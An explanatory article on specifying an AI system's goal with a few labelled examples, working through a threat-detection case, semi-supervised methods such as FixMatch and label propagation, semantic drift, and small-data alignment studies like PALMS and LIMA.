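# Specifying a goal for an AI system with a small set of labelled examples

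## What does it mean to set a goal by labelled examples?

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, people tell a computer system what they want by giving it cases with the right answers. A bank that wants to detect fraud might label several thousand past payments as fraudulent or legitimate and leave the system to find a rule that reproduces those labels. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's essay *Software 2.0* (2017) contrasts this with ordinary programming, where a person writes every instruction. In the newer approach, the programmer states a goal for the program's behaviour, such as "satisfy a dataset of input output pairs of examples", supplies a rough skeleton of a program, and leaves a computer to search for a version that meets the goal.

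Labelling takes time and money, so people often label a small number of cases by hand and let the system learn mostly from unlabelled data. The example throughout is a messaging company that wants to flag messages that threaten a person. It has 10 million past messages, and experts label 400 of them "threat" or "no threat". These 400 messages and their labels are the labelled set, and the remaining messages are the unlabelled pool. The population is all the messages the system will process in use, including those that customers have yet to write, with the frequency at which each kind occurs. The company wants the system to work well on the population, but it knows the answer it wants for only 400 messages.

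Even collecting those 400 examples takes some thought, because threats are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI built a classifier for unwanted text, and reports that only 0.017% of the user prompts sampled contained hateful content involving threats. At that rate, the 10 million messages would include about 1,700 threats, and a random draw of 400 would have about a 93% chance of containing no threats. The company therefore has to search its messages for likely threats, perhaps with a crude search for violent words, so its labelled set will contain a far larger share of threats than the full 10 million.

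### How a model comes to match the labels

The company starts with a language model that has already gone through pretraining, a long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of unlabelled text. By the end of that stage, the model has learned a good deal about how people phrase anger, jokes and warnings, although nobody has told it which messages count as threats. The company then fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, here 300 of the 400 labelled messages. Markov and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT model after replacing its final layer with eight small output networks, one for each category of unwanted content.

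Fitting runs as a loop. The model reads one of the 300 messages and outputs a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the message is a threat. A loss function turns the distance between that estimate and the expert's label into a penalty. Under the common logistic loss, the penalty is −log *p* when the label is "threat" and −log(1 − *p*) when it is "no threat". A real threat to which the model gives *p* = 0.2 thus costs 1.61, and at *p* = 0.6 it costs 0.51. The training program then works out how the loss would change if each of the model's weights (the adjustable numbers that determine its output) moved slightly, and shifts them all a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

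new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The loop then repeats with another message. The company stops it once the model's answers match a chosen percentage of the labels. At 99%, the model agrees with the experts on 297 of the 300 messages.

A much older algorithm, the perceptron, is simple enough to follow by hand. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, presents it as a first case of the same loop. Suppose the model has three weights, for the words "kill", "you" and "stage", and a message's score is the sum of the weights of the words it contains. A threat should score at least 1 and a harmless message at most −1. Whenever a threat scores below 1, the algorithm adds 1 to the weight of each word in it. Whenever a harmless message scores above −1, the algorithm subtracts 1 from the weight of each word in it.

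There are two labelled messages: "I will kill you", a threat, and "You will kill it on stage tonight", which is encouragement. The weights for "kill", "you" and "stage" all start at zero. The threat scores 0, so the weights for "kill" and "you" rise to 1. The encouragement now scores 2, so all three weights fall by 1, which undoes the first correction and leaves "stage" at −1. Taking the messages in turn, the algorithm settles after seven corrections on weights of 1, 1 and −3, which correctly give the threat a positive score (2) and the encouragement a negative one (−1). Without the weight for "stage", the algorithm would never have settled, because both messages contain "kill" and "you" and would always get the same score. No set of labels can teach a model a distinction that it can't represent.

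These are not the only weights that work. Weights of 2, −1 and −2 also give both messages acceptable scores, yet the two settings disagree about "How are you?": the first flags it as a threat and the second does not. Nothing in the two labels favours either setting. The algorithm arrived at the first because of where it starts and how it makes corrections. A tendency of this kind, to prefer some rules over others that fit the same examples equally well, is the method's inductive bias. Engineers can change it deliberately, for instance by adding a penalty for large weights to the loss. (In this case the penalty would help, as the rule that flags "How are you?" needs the larger weights.)

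The loop lowers the loss, although the company wants fewer mistakes. It cannot minimise the number of mistakes directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no verdicts and so doesn't show which way to adjust them. Hardt and Recht also note that finding the weights with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard even for linear rules like the one above, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Practitioners instead minimise a smoother stand-in and hope that the number of mistakes falls too. Theory sometimes guarantees that it will, but more often people find out by trial and error.

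### Error on the labelled set and error on the population

Write *f* for the fitted model, *x* for a message and *y* for its correct label. For a labelled set *S* of *n* messages, the error on the labelled set is the average loss over those messages:

R_S(f) = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The error on the population is the loss that the company should expect on a message drawn at random from everything the system will meet in use:

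R(f) = E[loss(f(X), Y)]

Here E is the average over the population, and *X* and *Y* are a randomly drawn message and its label. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, both quantities are the share of messages that the model gets wrong. A model that mislabels 3 of its 300 training messages has an error of 1% on them.

Anyone who holds the 300 messages can compute the first quantity exactly. Nobody can compute the second, because it depends on messages that no expert has read and on some that do not exist yet. Hardt and Recht connect the two with an identity:

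R(f) = R_S(f) + [R(f) − R_S(f)]

The term in brackets is the generalisation gap, which depends on how a model trained on some cases behaves on others. Fitting shrinks the first term on the right but may still leave the gap large. A small gap is also not enough to ensure that the classifier catches threats. If threats made up 0.017% of messages in both training and use, a classifier that never flagged anything would have about the same error on both. It would be right on 99.983% of messages while catching no threats.

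To estimate the gap, the company keeps 100 of its 400 labelled messages out of training. Suppose the fitted model gets 4 of these held-out examples wrong. Its error on them is then 4%, compared with 1% on the training messages. The 4% is the better estimate of its error on the population, though its precision depends on how many messages the company held out.

That inference assumes that the held-out messages resemble the ones met in use. A difference between the cases used for training or testing and those met in use is called a distribution shift. The company already has one, because its search for violent words filled the labelled set with threats. It would have another if it opened its service to teenagers whose slang appears nowhere in the 400. OpenAI's team met a similar problem, because public datasets of abusive text consist mostly of short passages from sources such as Twitter and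 Wikipedia, while the prompts in OpenAI's own traffic were usually much longer. Markov and colleagues measured performance on that traffic with a score from 0 to 1, which is higher when a classifier finds more of the unwanted cases with fewer false alarms. For self-harm, a model trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.063, and adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score only to 0.086. Adding 60,000 labelled samples from the traffic itself raised it to 0.621. This last batch was the smallest of the three, so the number of labels can hardly explain the jump. The score probably rose because the new samples matched real traffic, though they may also have contained more genuine cases of self-harm.

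### What a small labelled set is for

The most direct use of the labels, and the one described so far, is to fine-tune a model on them and let it flag messages itself. Engineers can also leave a large pretrained model's weights unchanged and fit a small classifier, called a probe, to its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 pretrained models with between 32 and a million labels, and tested them on 36,000 separate examples per task. One task was to tell true factual statements from false ones. On this task, a probe on a model with 0.5 billion weights needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to the best performance it could reach. A probe on a model of the same family with 72 billion weights needed about 240. Whether 300 labels count as few therefore depends a good deal on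 the model.

The company can also extend its labels to the unlabelled pool. It fits a model to the 300 labelled messages, uses that model to label messages that no expert has read, and then trains on these pseudo-labels as if experts had supplied them. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), an account of how engineers built the language model Apertus, describes a variant. Volunteers labelled samples of the data intended for fine-tuning, the team used those labels to compare several classifiers, and the one they chose labelled the complete dataset. Most of the labels therefore reflect the volunteers' judgement only indirectly, through the classifier, and include any mistakes it makes.

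Engineers can also use a fitted classifier to evaluate another system. If the company had a chatbot that drafted replies to customers, the threat classifier could score each draft, and engineers could block the bad ones or train the chatbot towards drafts that score well. Markov and colleagues hoped their classifier would help to moderate, evaluate and guide language models. Mistakes matter more here than in plain flagging, because a wrong score can affect what the second system learns to do.

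Some labels serve only for testing, like the company's 100 held-out messages. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) uses human labels on about 1.25 million online comments to test language models as labellers. One of the models, Haiku, flagged 65% of the comments that humans had labelled toxic and 19% of the rest. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company would want to know this before letting such a model label its pool.

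The same 400 messages have to supply all these uses. A message that has been used for fitting is of little use as a test, because the loop has pushed the model towards the right answer on that message.

### Why people choose examples

People can often recognise what they want without being able to define it. Hardt and Recht ask the reader to imagine assigning a probability to every possible image of a cat, which seems no easier than deciding whether a given image contains one. O'Reilly's *The road to Software 2.0* describes the alternative as programming by example, which means collecting cases of correct and incorrect behaviour, labelling them, and training a model to behave correctly on new inputs. This approach is well suited to detecting threats. "I will kill you" is a threat in most messages but may be harmless in a short story, and one sentence in the data that Markov and colleagues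 discuss warns that threatening to kill immigrants leads to jail. A list of forbidden words would flag all of these, whereas an expert can tell them apart in seconds.

Recognising examples takes more effort than this suggests, however. The OpenAI team found that when instructions were imprecise, labellers relied on their own judgement and produced inconsistent labels, which made it harder for the model to learn. The team then wrote detailed definitions of each category and held regular meetings about borderline cases. A team that specifies a goal by examples still has to decide what counts as a threat, but it avoids the harder job of turning that decision into a rule exact enough for a computer to follow.

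Few examples are labelled mostly because expert time is expensive. At 30 seconds a message, an expert would need a little over three hours to label 400 messages and about 83,000 hours to label 10 million. Cheaper labellers are an alternative, but a small set of expert labels can sometimes work better. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a blog post summarising work at Google Research, reports that between 250 and 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 from crowd workers, and that the resulting 3.25-billion-parameter model agreed with experts 55–65% more closely. The experts also labelled different cases from the crowd, mainly ones the model found difficult, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from expertise and how much from the choice of cases.

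## How can unlabelled data make a few labels go a long way?

Engineers can learn from ten million unlabelled messages which phrases occur together, which messages resemble one another and which kinds of message are common. If threats resemble one another more than they resemble other messages, an expert needs only a few labels to identify the group as threats. Engineers use this information in two ways, often in the same system. They can pretrain a model on unlabelled text, so that it computes useful features before anyone labels a message, and they can spread the few labels they have across the unlabelled messages.

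### Choosing among features the model already has

Some of a pretrained model's activations, alone or in combination, rise and fall with properties such as hostility or humour. Hostile messages tend to stay hostile, so a model that tracks hostility predicts the next word better.

To use these features, the company freezes the model's weights and fits a probe, in this case a linear classifier. It runs each of the 300 training messages through the model once and stores the resulting features, h₁ to h_d. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

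score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The fitting loop then adjusts only the weights *w* and the constant *b*. If the model supplies 1,000 features, the loop has to fit 1,001 numbers instead of the billions inside the model. There are still fewer labels than numbers to fit, so a penalty on large weights usually helps to choose among the settings that fit the labels.

Suppose, unrealistically, that there are only two features, one for hostility and one for talk of performing. "I will kill you" might have features of 0.9 and 0.1, and "You will kill it on stage tonight" features of 0.2 and 0.8. With weights of 4 and −4 and *b* = 0, the first message scores 3.2 and the second −2.4, which correspond to probabilities of 0.96 and 0.08. A classifier that only counted "kill", "you" and "stage" would give a new message, "I'm going to break his legs", a score of 0. But if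 the pretrained model gives that message features of 0.85 and 0.05, it scores 3.2 and the company catches it. The classifier learned which feature to use from the two labels, and pretraining had already connected broken legs with hostility.

The classifier can only use distinctions that the frozen features capture. This probably explains why Wu and Wei's probes needed far fewer labels on a large model than on a small one. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy also depends on the task. They trained linear classifiers on the frozen features of two pretrained image models, CLIP and DINOv2. With limited labels, the classifiers reached 85.0% and 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The harder tasks included counting objects in synthetic scenes and grading eye disease,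 and accuracy on some of them was below 42%.

The same mechanism may help explain why small fine-tuning sets can change a language model so much. Some researchers argue that pretrained models already have a concept of human values, which labels could identify.

### Spreading labels across the pool

Suppose the company's search for violent words returns 10,000 messages, and a program sorts them by similarity into 20 groups of 500. In each group, 490 messages should get the same label, which is "threat" for three groups and "harmless" for the other 17. An expert labels one typical message from each group, and the company copies that label to the other 499. With 20 labels from the expert, the company labels 9,800 of the 10,000 messages correctly, or 98%.

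Now suppose that one of the 20 labels is wrong. The company gets 490 messages wrong in that group instead of 10, and its overall accuracy falls to 93.2%:

(19 × 98% + 1 × 2%) / 20 = 93.2%

If the group is mostly threats, this figure understates the damage, because the share of threats the company catches falls from 90% to 60%.

This can happen even if the expert never makes a mistake. A message drawn at random from a group has a 2% chance of being one of its ten exceptions, so labelling one random message per group leaves about a one-in-three chance that at least one group gets the wrong label. Labelling three random messages per group and using the majority label reduces that chance to about 2%, but requires 40 more labels.

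The groups also have to be small enough. If the company sorted all 10 million messages into 20 equal groups, each would contain 500,000 messages. All of the roughly 1,700 threats could then be in a single group that was still more than 99% harmless, and one label per group would miss them all.

Real messages rarely fall into such tidy groups, so engineers use methods that spread labels gradually. In one method, self-training, the company pseudo-labels the pool in rounds. In each round, it adds only the model's most confident predictions to the training data and then retrains the model. The retrained model may make confident predictions for messages where the old one had low confidence, so each round can add labels to more of the pool.

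Label propagation treats each message as a node in a network and links each pair of similar messages, giving more similar pairs a larger weight. The program fixes the labelled nodes at 1 for "threat" and 0 for "no threat". It then repeatedly sets every other node to the weighted average of its neighbours until the values stop changing. For example, four messages might form a chain, A–B–C–D, in which A is labelled a threat, D is labelled harmless and every link has weight 1. B settles at 0.67 and C at 0.33, which is not very informative. If B and C have little in common and the link between them has a weight of only 0.1, B settles at 0.92 and C at 0.08, because labels spread mostly between similar messages.

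In co-training, two models look at different parts of each case and label examples for each other. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, give the example of classifying a web page by topic, where one model could use the words on the page and the other the links that point to it. The company could give one model the text of a message and the other the recipient's reply. When a recipient answers "I'm calling the police", the second model can label the message confidently even if the first can't classify it from the wording. The original version of co-training requires each part to be enough on its own to determine the label. It also requires the two parts to be independent once the label is known, so that the models don't tend to make the same mistakes. Messages and their replies would meet these requirements only roughly.

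### FixMatch, step by step

A well-known form of self-training comes from Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*. Their algorithm classifies images, and it relies on the fact that flipping or distorting a photograph of a cat doesn't stop it being a photograph of a cat. Each training step uses 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled image:

1. The program makes a weakly altered copy. It flips the image horizontally half the time and shifts it by up to 12.5% in each direction.
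2. The model gives a probability for each category on this copy. If the highest probability is at least 0.95, that category becomes the image's pseudo-label. If not, the image has no effect on this step.
3. The program makes a strongly altered copy, with heavy distortions and a patch blanked out.
4. The loss function penalises the model if it gives the pseudo-label a low probability on the strongly altered copy.

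For example, if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.97 on the weakly altered copy and 0.40 on the strongly altered one, the penalty is −log 0.40, or about 0.92. If the first probability had been 0.90, there would have been no penalty.

The complete loss adds this to the ordinary loss on labelled images:

total loss = L_labelled + λ × L_unlabelled

L_labelled = average of −log p(correct label | weakly altered image)

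L_unlabelled = average of [1 if highest probability ≥ 0.95, otherwise 0] × −log p(pseudo-label | strongly altered image)

The second average covers all 448 unlabelled images, including those below the threshold, which count as zero. The number λ sets the weight of the unlabelled images, and Sohn and colleagues used λ = 1 in most experiments. Few unlabelled images pass the threshold early in training, so the labelled images dominate. The influence of the unlabelled images grows as the model becomes more confident.

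Using both weak and strong alterations matters because a model learns little from training on its own confident answer to the same image. Training it to give that answer for a much harder version pushes it to rely on features that survive distortion. When Sohn and colleagues replaced the strong alterations with weak ones, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%.

On CIFAR-10, FixMatch reached 94.93% accuracy with 250 labels and 88.61% with 40, or four per category. Ordinary pseudo-labelling, without the strong alterations, got only about 50% right with 250 labels. These results were striking in 2020, especially as the models started from random weights. But CIFAR-10 is a convenient pool because, unlike the company's pool, its unlabelled images all belong to one of the ten categories and each category is equally common.

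With one label per category, the results depended heavily on which images carried the labels. Four random sets of ten images gave accuracies between 49% and 85%. Sohn and colleagues then chose the ten images for how typical they were of their categories. The most typical images gave a median accuracy of 78%, while the least typical gave 10%, no better than guessing. (They ranked the images using models trained on all the labels, so nobody could use this method to choose which images to label in the first place.)

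Applying FixMatch to text requires some care because strongly altering a message can change its meaning. A program could drop words at random, but dropping "not" from "I will not hurt you" turns a reassurance into a threat. The loss would then train the model to give both versions the same label.

### Does the pool still help a pretrained model?

FixMatch trained a model from scratch, whereas engineers today usually start from a pretrained model, which has already learned from a vast amount of other data. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the unlabelled pool still helps in that case. They chose six image tasks on which frozen features did poorly, and compared FixMatch and three newer methods with fine-tuning on the labelled images alone, using two quantities of labels for each task. They chose every method's settings by the same procedure, which used no extra labels. Otherwise, a method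 can appear to need few labels when its designers have used many more to tune it.

Fine-tuning on labels alone often did as well or better. The table gives average accuracy over the 12 settings with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. SoftMatch, a successor to FixMatch, gives less confident pseudo-labels a lower weight instead of discarding them.

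| Pretrained model | Labels only | FixMatch | SoftMatch | Pooled pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 55.7% | 53.7% | 59.7% | 60.5% |
| DINOv2 | 56.0% | 47.6% | 50.2% | 61.2% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On satellite images with two labels per category, SoftMatch raised CLIP's accuracy from 72.1% to 83.7%. On a task of judging distances in driving scenes, with five labels per category, FixMatch reduced DINOv2's accuracy from 46.7% to 14.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noisy pseudo-labels can damage the general features learned in pretraining, at least when training can change all the weights. The poor DINOv2 results in the table suggest that training only a few added weights doesn't always prevent this.

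The last column shows their own remedy. They fine-tuned both CLIP and DINOv2 on the labels in two ways and gave each of the four models one vote on every unlabelled image. They then trained a fresh copy of a pretrained model on the pooled votes. Equal votes keep systematically more confident models from dominating the result. The team trained on every pseudo-label rather than setting a confidence threshold, because a good threshold is hard to choose. Pooling worked better than simple self-training, which averaged 54.7% for CLIP and 52.9% for DINOv2, slightly worse than labels alone in both cases. Part of the gain may have little to do with the unlabelled images, though, because a DINOv2 model trained on CLIP's votes also benefits from what CLIP learned in its own pretraining.

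The company's baseline should therefore be a good pretrained model fine-tuned on its 300 labels. The company should trust a method that uses the unlabelled pool only if that method beats the baseline on the held-out messages.

### What spreading labels assumes

All of these methods assume that similar cases tend to share a label, which researchers call the cluster assumption. A closely related assumption is that the boundary between labels runs through regions with few cases. If both hold, a method can find the boundaries from the unlabelled pool and needs labels only to identify what lies on each side.

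Without some assumption of this kind, the pool may be almost useless. *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) studies an idealised learner that is told exactly how common every possible unlabelled case is, as if it had an infinite pool. The paper considers simple rules on a line, such as "everything above this point is a threat", and makes no assumptions about how the labels relate to the cases. It proves that, for smooth distributions, this information cannot reduce the number of labels needed by more than a constant factor, such as 2. One way to see why is to imagine stretching and squeezing the line until the cases lie evenly along it. The boundary could still be anywhere, so only labels can locate it.

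Ben-David and colleagues also showed that searching for sparse regions can mislead a learner even when each label has its own neat cluster. Suppose harmless messages form a bell curve centred on 0, and threats form one centred on 4 that is twice as wide. The best boundary is at about 1.7, but the emptiest point between the two curves is at about 2.4, because the wider curve spreads further towards the narrow one. A classifier with its boundary at the emptiest point makes about a quarter more mistakes than the best one, and twice as many in a more extreme example. A learner that ignored the unlabelled pool and used a modest number of labels would avoid this problem.

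Other theorists have been more optimistic. Singh and colleagues (2008), in *Unlabeled Data*, identified large classes of problems where a learner that uses the pool does significantly better than one that doesn't. Theorists disagree mostly about which assumptions are reasonable. Even under a strict version of the cluster assumption, Ben-David and colleagues calculate that the pool can reduce the number of labels by a factor of at most about *d*, the number of dimensions in the data. They present this as a limitation, but with 1,000 features it still allows up to about a thousandfold reduction.

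Wei and colleagues explain how self-training can correct some of its own mistakes. Two cases are neighbours if small changes to each could produce the same result. The first condition, expansion, is that any small set of cases with the same true label has a neighbourhood at least *c* times as large as the set, where *c* is greater than 1. The second, separation, is that cases with different labels are rarely neighbours. Training must also push the model towards giving neighbours the same answer, as FixMatch does.

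Suppose a first model gives the wrong pseudo-label to 49 of 490 threats, and *c* is 3. The neighbourhood of those 49 contains at least 147 threats, so at least 98 of them are outside the 49 and have the right pseudo-label. A model that gives neighbours the same label cannot match the pseudo-labels of both groups, and it matches more of them by matching the 98. It therefore tends to correct the 49, although no expert has looked at them. Wei and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the final model will have high accuracy on the true labels.

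Nobody can check expansion directly on a training set, because it concerns the whole population and the training cases lie too far apart. The team instead looked for it in artificially generated images, where they could search for neighbours at will. Expansion also doesn't help when a wrong label has flipped an entire isolated group. None of the 500 messages in such a group has a correctly labelled neighbour, so a model can be perfectly consistent and still wrong about nearly all of them.

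### How mistakes build up

Self-training can also go wrong gradually. Suppose the company's model correctly learns that "I'll destroy you" is a threat and then confidently gives the same label to "I'll destroy you at chess tonight". In the next round that mistake is training data, so the model becomes more likely to flag other messages about chess, and each one it flags strengthens the pattern. Raising the confidence threshold delays this but doesn't rule it out, because the same model produces both the label and the confidence.

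Researchers who build word lists from text call this semantic drift. They start with a few examples of a category, find the phrases that tend to surround them, use those phrases to find more examples, and repeat. A list of gemstones that picks up "Ruby" and "Pearl" may soon be full of women's names. Murphy and Curran's *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping* describes one remedy, building lists for several categories at once and letting them constrain one another.

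*Coupling Semi-Supervised Learning of Categories and Relations* (2009) takes this further with the Coupled Bootstrap Learner, later renamed the Coupled Pattern Learner. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues gave the program 10 to 20 examples of each of 16 categories, such as cities, athletes and board games, and similar numbers of examples of relations, such as which company a person runs. The program then searched about 514 million sentences from the web. In each round it added as many as 100 new examples and five new phrases to every category. The researchers also specified which categories exclude each other, so once the program accepted "Boston" as a city, "Boston" became a counterexample for scientists. The program accepted a pair of names as a chief executive and a company only if it had already classified one as a person and the other as a company.

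Carlson and colleagues measured the effect by switching off the sharing of new examples between categories and checking samples of what the program had added. After 5, 10 and 15 rounds, 84%, 70% and 63% of its category examples were correct without sharing, compared with 92%, 82% and 83% with it. For board games, 30% were correct after 15 rounds without sharing and 89% with it. The checks on relations made an even greater difference in some cases. Without them, none of the sampled claims about which athlete plays for which team were correct by the fifteenth round, while all of those sampled from the full system were.

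The constraints didn't work well for every category. Only 20% of the hobbies the full system had accepted by round 15 were correct, perhaps because few of the other categories were close enough to hobbies to provide useful counterexamples. The company should therefore label the things its model is likely to confuse with threats, such as game talk, song lyrics and jokes between friends, and treat each as a separate category.

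Drift can also begin before the first round. *Erasing the Bias* (2024) points out that pretrained models may favour some groups of categories because their pretraining data contained more of them, and any such bias will carry over to their pseudo-labels. The starting examples matter too. McIntosh and Curran (2009), in *Reducing semantic drift with bagging and distributional similarity*, found that examples suited to one list-building algorithm could work very badly with another. They used this variation to reduce drift by running the process from many different samples of starting examples and combining the results.

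As a precaution, an expert can read a random sample of the new pseudo-labels after every round and stop the process when too many are wrong. Checking 30 messages at 30 seconds each takes 15 minutes.

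## How few examples have been enough to change a language model's behaviour?

The company's labels have so far been single verdicts, "threat" or "no threat". If it also wants a chatbot to reply to customers, it needs labels of another kind, namely written answers that show how a good reply reads. The fitting loop barely changes. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and the loss penalises the model for giving a low probability to each token of the answer a person wrote:

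loss = −[log p(token₁ | question) + log p(token₂ | question, token₁) + …]

A 200-word answer gives the training loop at least 200 predictions to correct, while a "threat" label gives it one. Eighty written answers therefore provide far more training than eighty labels, so comparing the number of examples can be misleading when their lengths differ this much.

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers showed how few written answers it took to change a large language model's behaviour. Developers have since replaced those models, so the numbers are out of date, but people still disagree about how to interpret them.

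### Eighty answers

Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, fine-tuned eight sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. They first chose eight sensitive categories, such as health, relationships and terrorism, and wrote a position on each. Their position on human characteristics, for instance, was that the model should treat beauty and likeability as subjective.

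A professional writer then answered 80 questions in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy were on broad topics such as history, science and government policy, including one about why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", covered categories where the model had done badly in early tests, and the researchers gave the writer an outline for these. Training went through the 80 answers twice, four at a time, so it adjusted the largest model's weights only 40 times.

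The number 80 came out of two rounds of testing. The researchers first fine-tuned the largest model on more and more of their own answers and checked whether it punctuated correctly, answered the question and kept to the length of the training answers. These measures of form mostly levelled off at around 60 examples. They collected 70 to be safely past that point, evaluated the result, and added ten for the weak categories. Solaiman and Dennison report no similar curve for the values they wanted to teach, so the experiment shows that 80 answers had an effect, but not that 80 were enough.

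The researchers fine-tuned a control set of models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, because any well-written text might have improved the model. They asked every model 40 new questions, five in each category, and collected three answers to each. Human raters, who didn't know which model had written each answer, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for how well they matched the positions. The models trained on the 80 answers did better in every category. The average score rose from 3.04 to 4.23 for relationships and from 2.38 to 3.58 for politics, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 for terrorism. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, the original model answered yes, while the fine-tuned model answered no but then defended some killing of civilians in war.

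The researchers also used Perspective, an automated tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. The fine-tuned models had the lowest scores, and the control models scored between them and the original models, which suggests that good prose alone helps a little. But the control passages were not answers to questions, so some of the difference between the control and fine-tuned models may come from the question-and-answer format rather than from the positions the answers took.

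Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no close counterpart among the 80 examples, so the models were generalising well beyond those examples. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the models were drawing on similar text from pretraining. That would fit their finding that the effect grew with model size. The largest model had the highest toxicity score of any size before fine-tuning and the lowest afterwards. The researchers conjectured that larger models would need fewer examples for the same change, but they did not test this because they gave every model the same 80.

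The fine-tuned model kept its other abilities almost intact, scoring within 1% of the original on 12 of 18 standard tests. But its associations changed in unintended ways. The researchers had each model complete sentences about different groups and looked at the most common descriptive words. For women, these changed from an insult and words about motherhood and anatomy to "independent", but also "tomboy". The largest fine-tuned model now described Muslims as "heterosexual", while some of the smaller ones still associated them with terrorism. Small fine-tuning sets can have much wider side effects than these.

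The quality of the answers mattered too. At first one of the researchers wrote them herself, but the model's output was no better than her samples and seemed more biased, so the team hired a writer.

### A thousand examples

Two years later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, and used no human ratings of the model's output. They wanted the prompts to vary widely and the answers to share the style of a helpful assistant. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. They used a Stack Exchange answer only if readers had rated it highly, it was neither very short nor very long, and it avoided the first person.

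Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of five other models, in the versions available in April 2023. They preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of cases and judged LIMA's at least as good in the other 43%. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as Claude's in 46% of cases, Google Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a model that started from the same weights and was trained on 52,000 examples.

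The human effort went slightly beyond the thousand examples, because the team also read the model's answers to another 50 prompts to choose which stage of training to keep. The test may have been a little easy, since the people who wrote most of the test prompts had been in contact with those who wrote training prompts.

Zhou and colleagues investigated why so few examples worked by training a smaller model on different sets and having ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. The model scored half a point higher when trained on 2,000 filtered examples from Stack Exchange than on 2,000 unfiltered ones. The filtered examples also led to higher scores than 2,000 good answers from wikiHow, where nearly every prompt asks how to do something. Adding more examples without more variety brought little improvement.

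LIMA could hold a coherent conversation over several turns, although none of the 1,000 examples contained one. Zhou and colleagues report that adding 30 handwritten dialogues greatly improved this ability. The model's pretraining data presumably included many conversations, and it learned from the 30 dialogues when to produce one.

LIMA did less well with harmful requests. Only 13 training prompts were toxic or malicious, each with an answer that refused at least in part and explained why. The model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent and 18 of the other 20. It was more likely to fail when the malicious intent was implicit. Ten prompts are too few for a precise estimate (six out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%), but the result suggests that preference scores alone are not enough to judge a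 model, because a company could fine-tune a chatbot that customers like but that still helps someone write a threat.

### Three examples and no training

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, asked whether a model's weights needed to change at all. They used pretrained models without further training and put the same general instructions and three worked examples before every user's question. Each example answer acknowledged the question, explained the details in order and ended with a summary and any safety warnings. Without such text, a pretrained model may repeat the question or invent more questions, because nobody has trained it to reply.

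The team tested this on 1,000 instructions from nine datasets and scored the answers for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. Strong pretrained models given the three examples matched or beat the versions their developers had fine-tuned, including Llama-2-70b-chat, which Meta had also trained on human preferences.

Lin and colleagues also compared a fine-tuned model with its pretrained version, token by token. The fine-tuned model wrote an answer. At each position, they gave the pretrained model the question and the answer so far, and noted where it ranked the token that the fine-tuned model had chosen. On average, the pretrained model ranked that token first in 77.7% of positions and in its top three in 92.2%. Most of the large differences came early in the answer and involved words such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot". For names, numbers and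 other facts, the pretrained model's first choice mostly matched the fine-tuned model's.

This is good evidence that the facts come from pretraining, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning changes little of importance. If a customer asks the chatbot how to frighten a former partner, the two models may differ only in whether they begin with "Sorry" or "Sure", and either model would continue a given opening in much the same way. The difference is tiny when counted in tokens, but it determines whether the customer gets help.

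### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Alignment often means training that makes a model behave as people intend. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough, because it only has to select a way of behaving that the model already has.

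The experiments fit this account, but much of the evidence comes from people or models choosing which answer they prefer, and they can prefer an answer for its style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked answers to school maths problems. On new maths problems, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA version more often, even though that version got many of the answers wrong.

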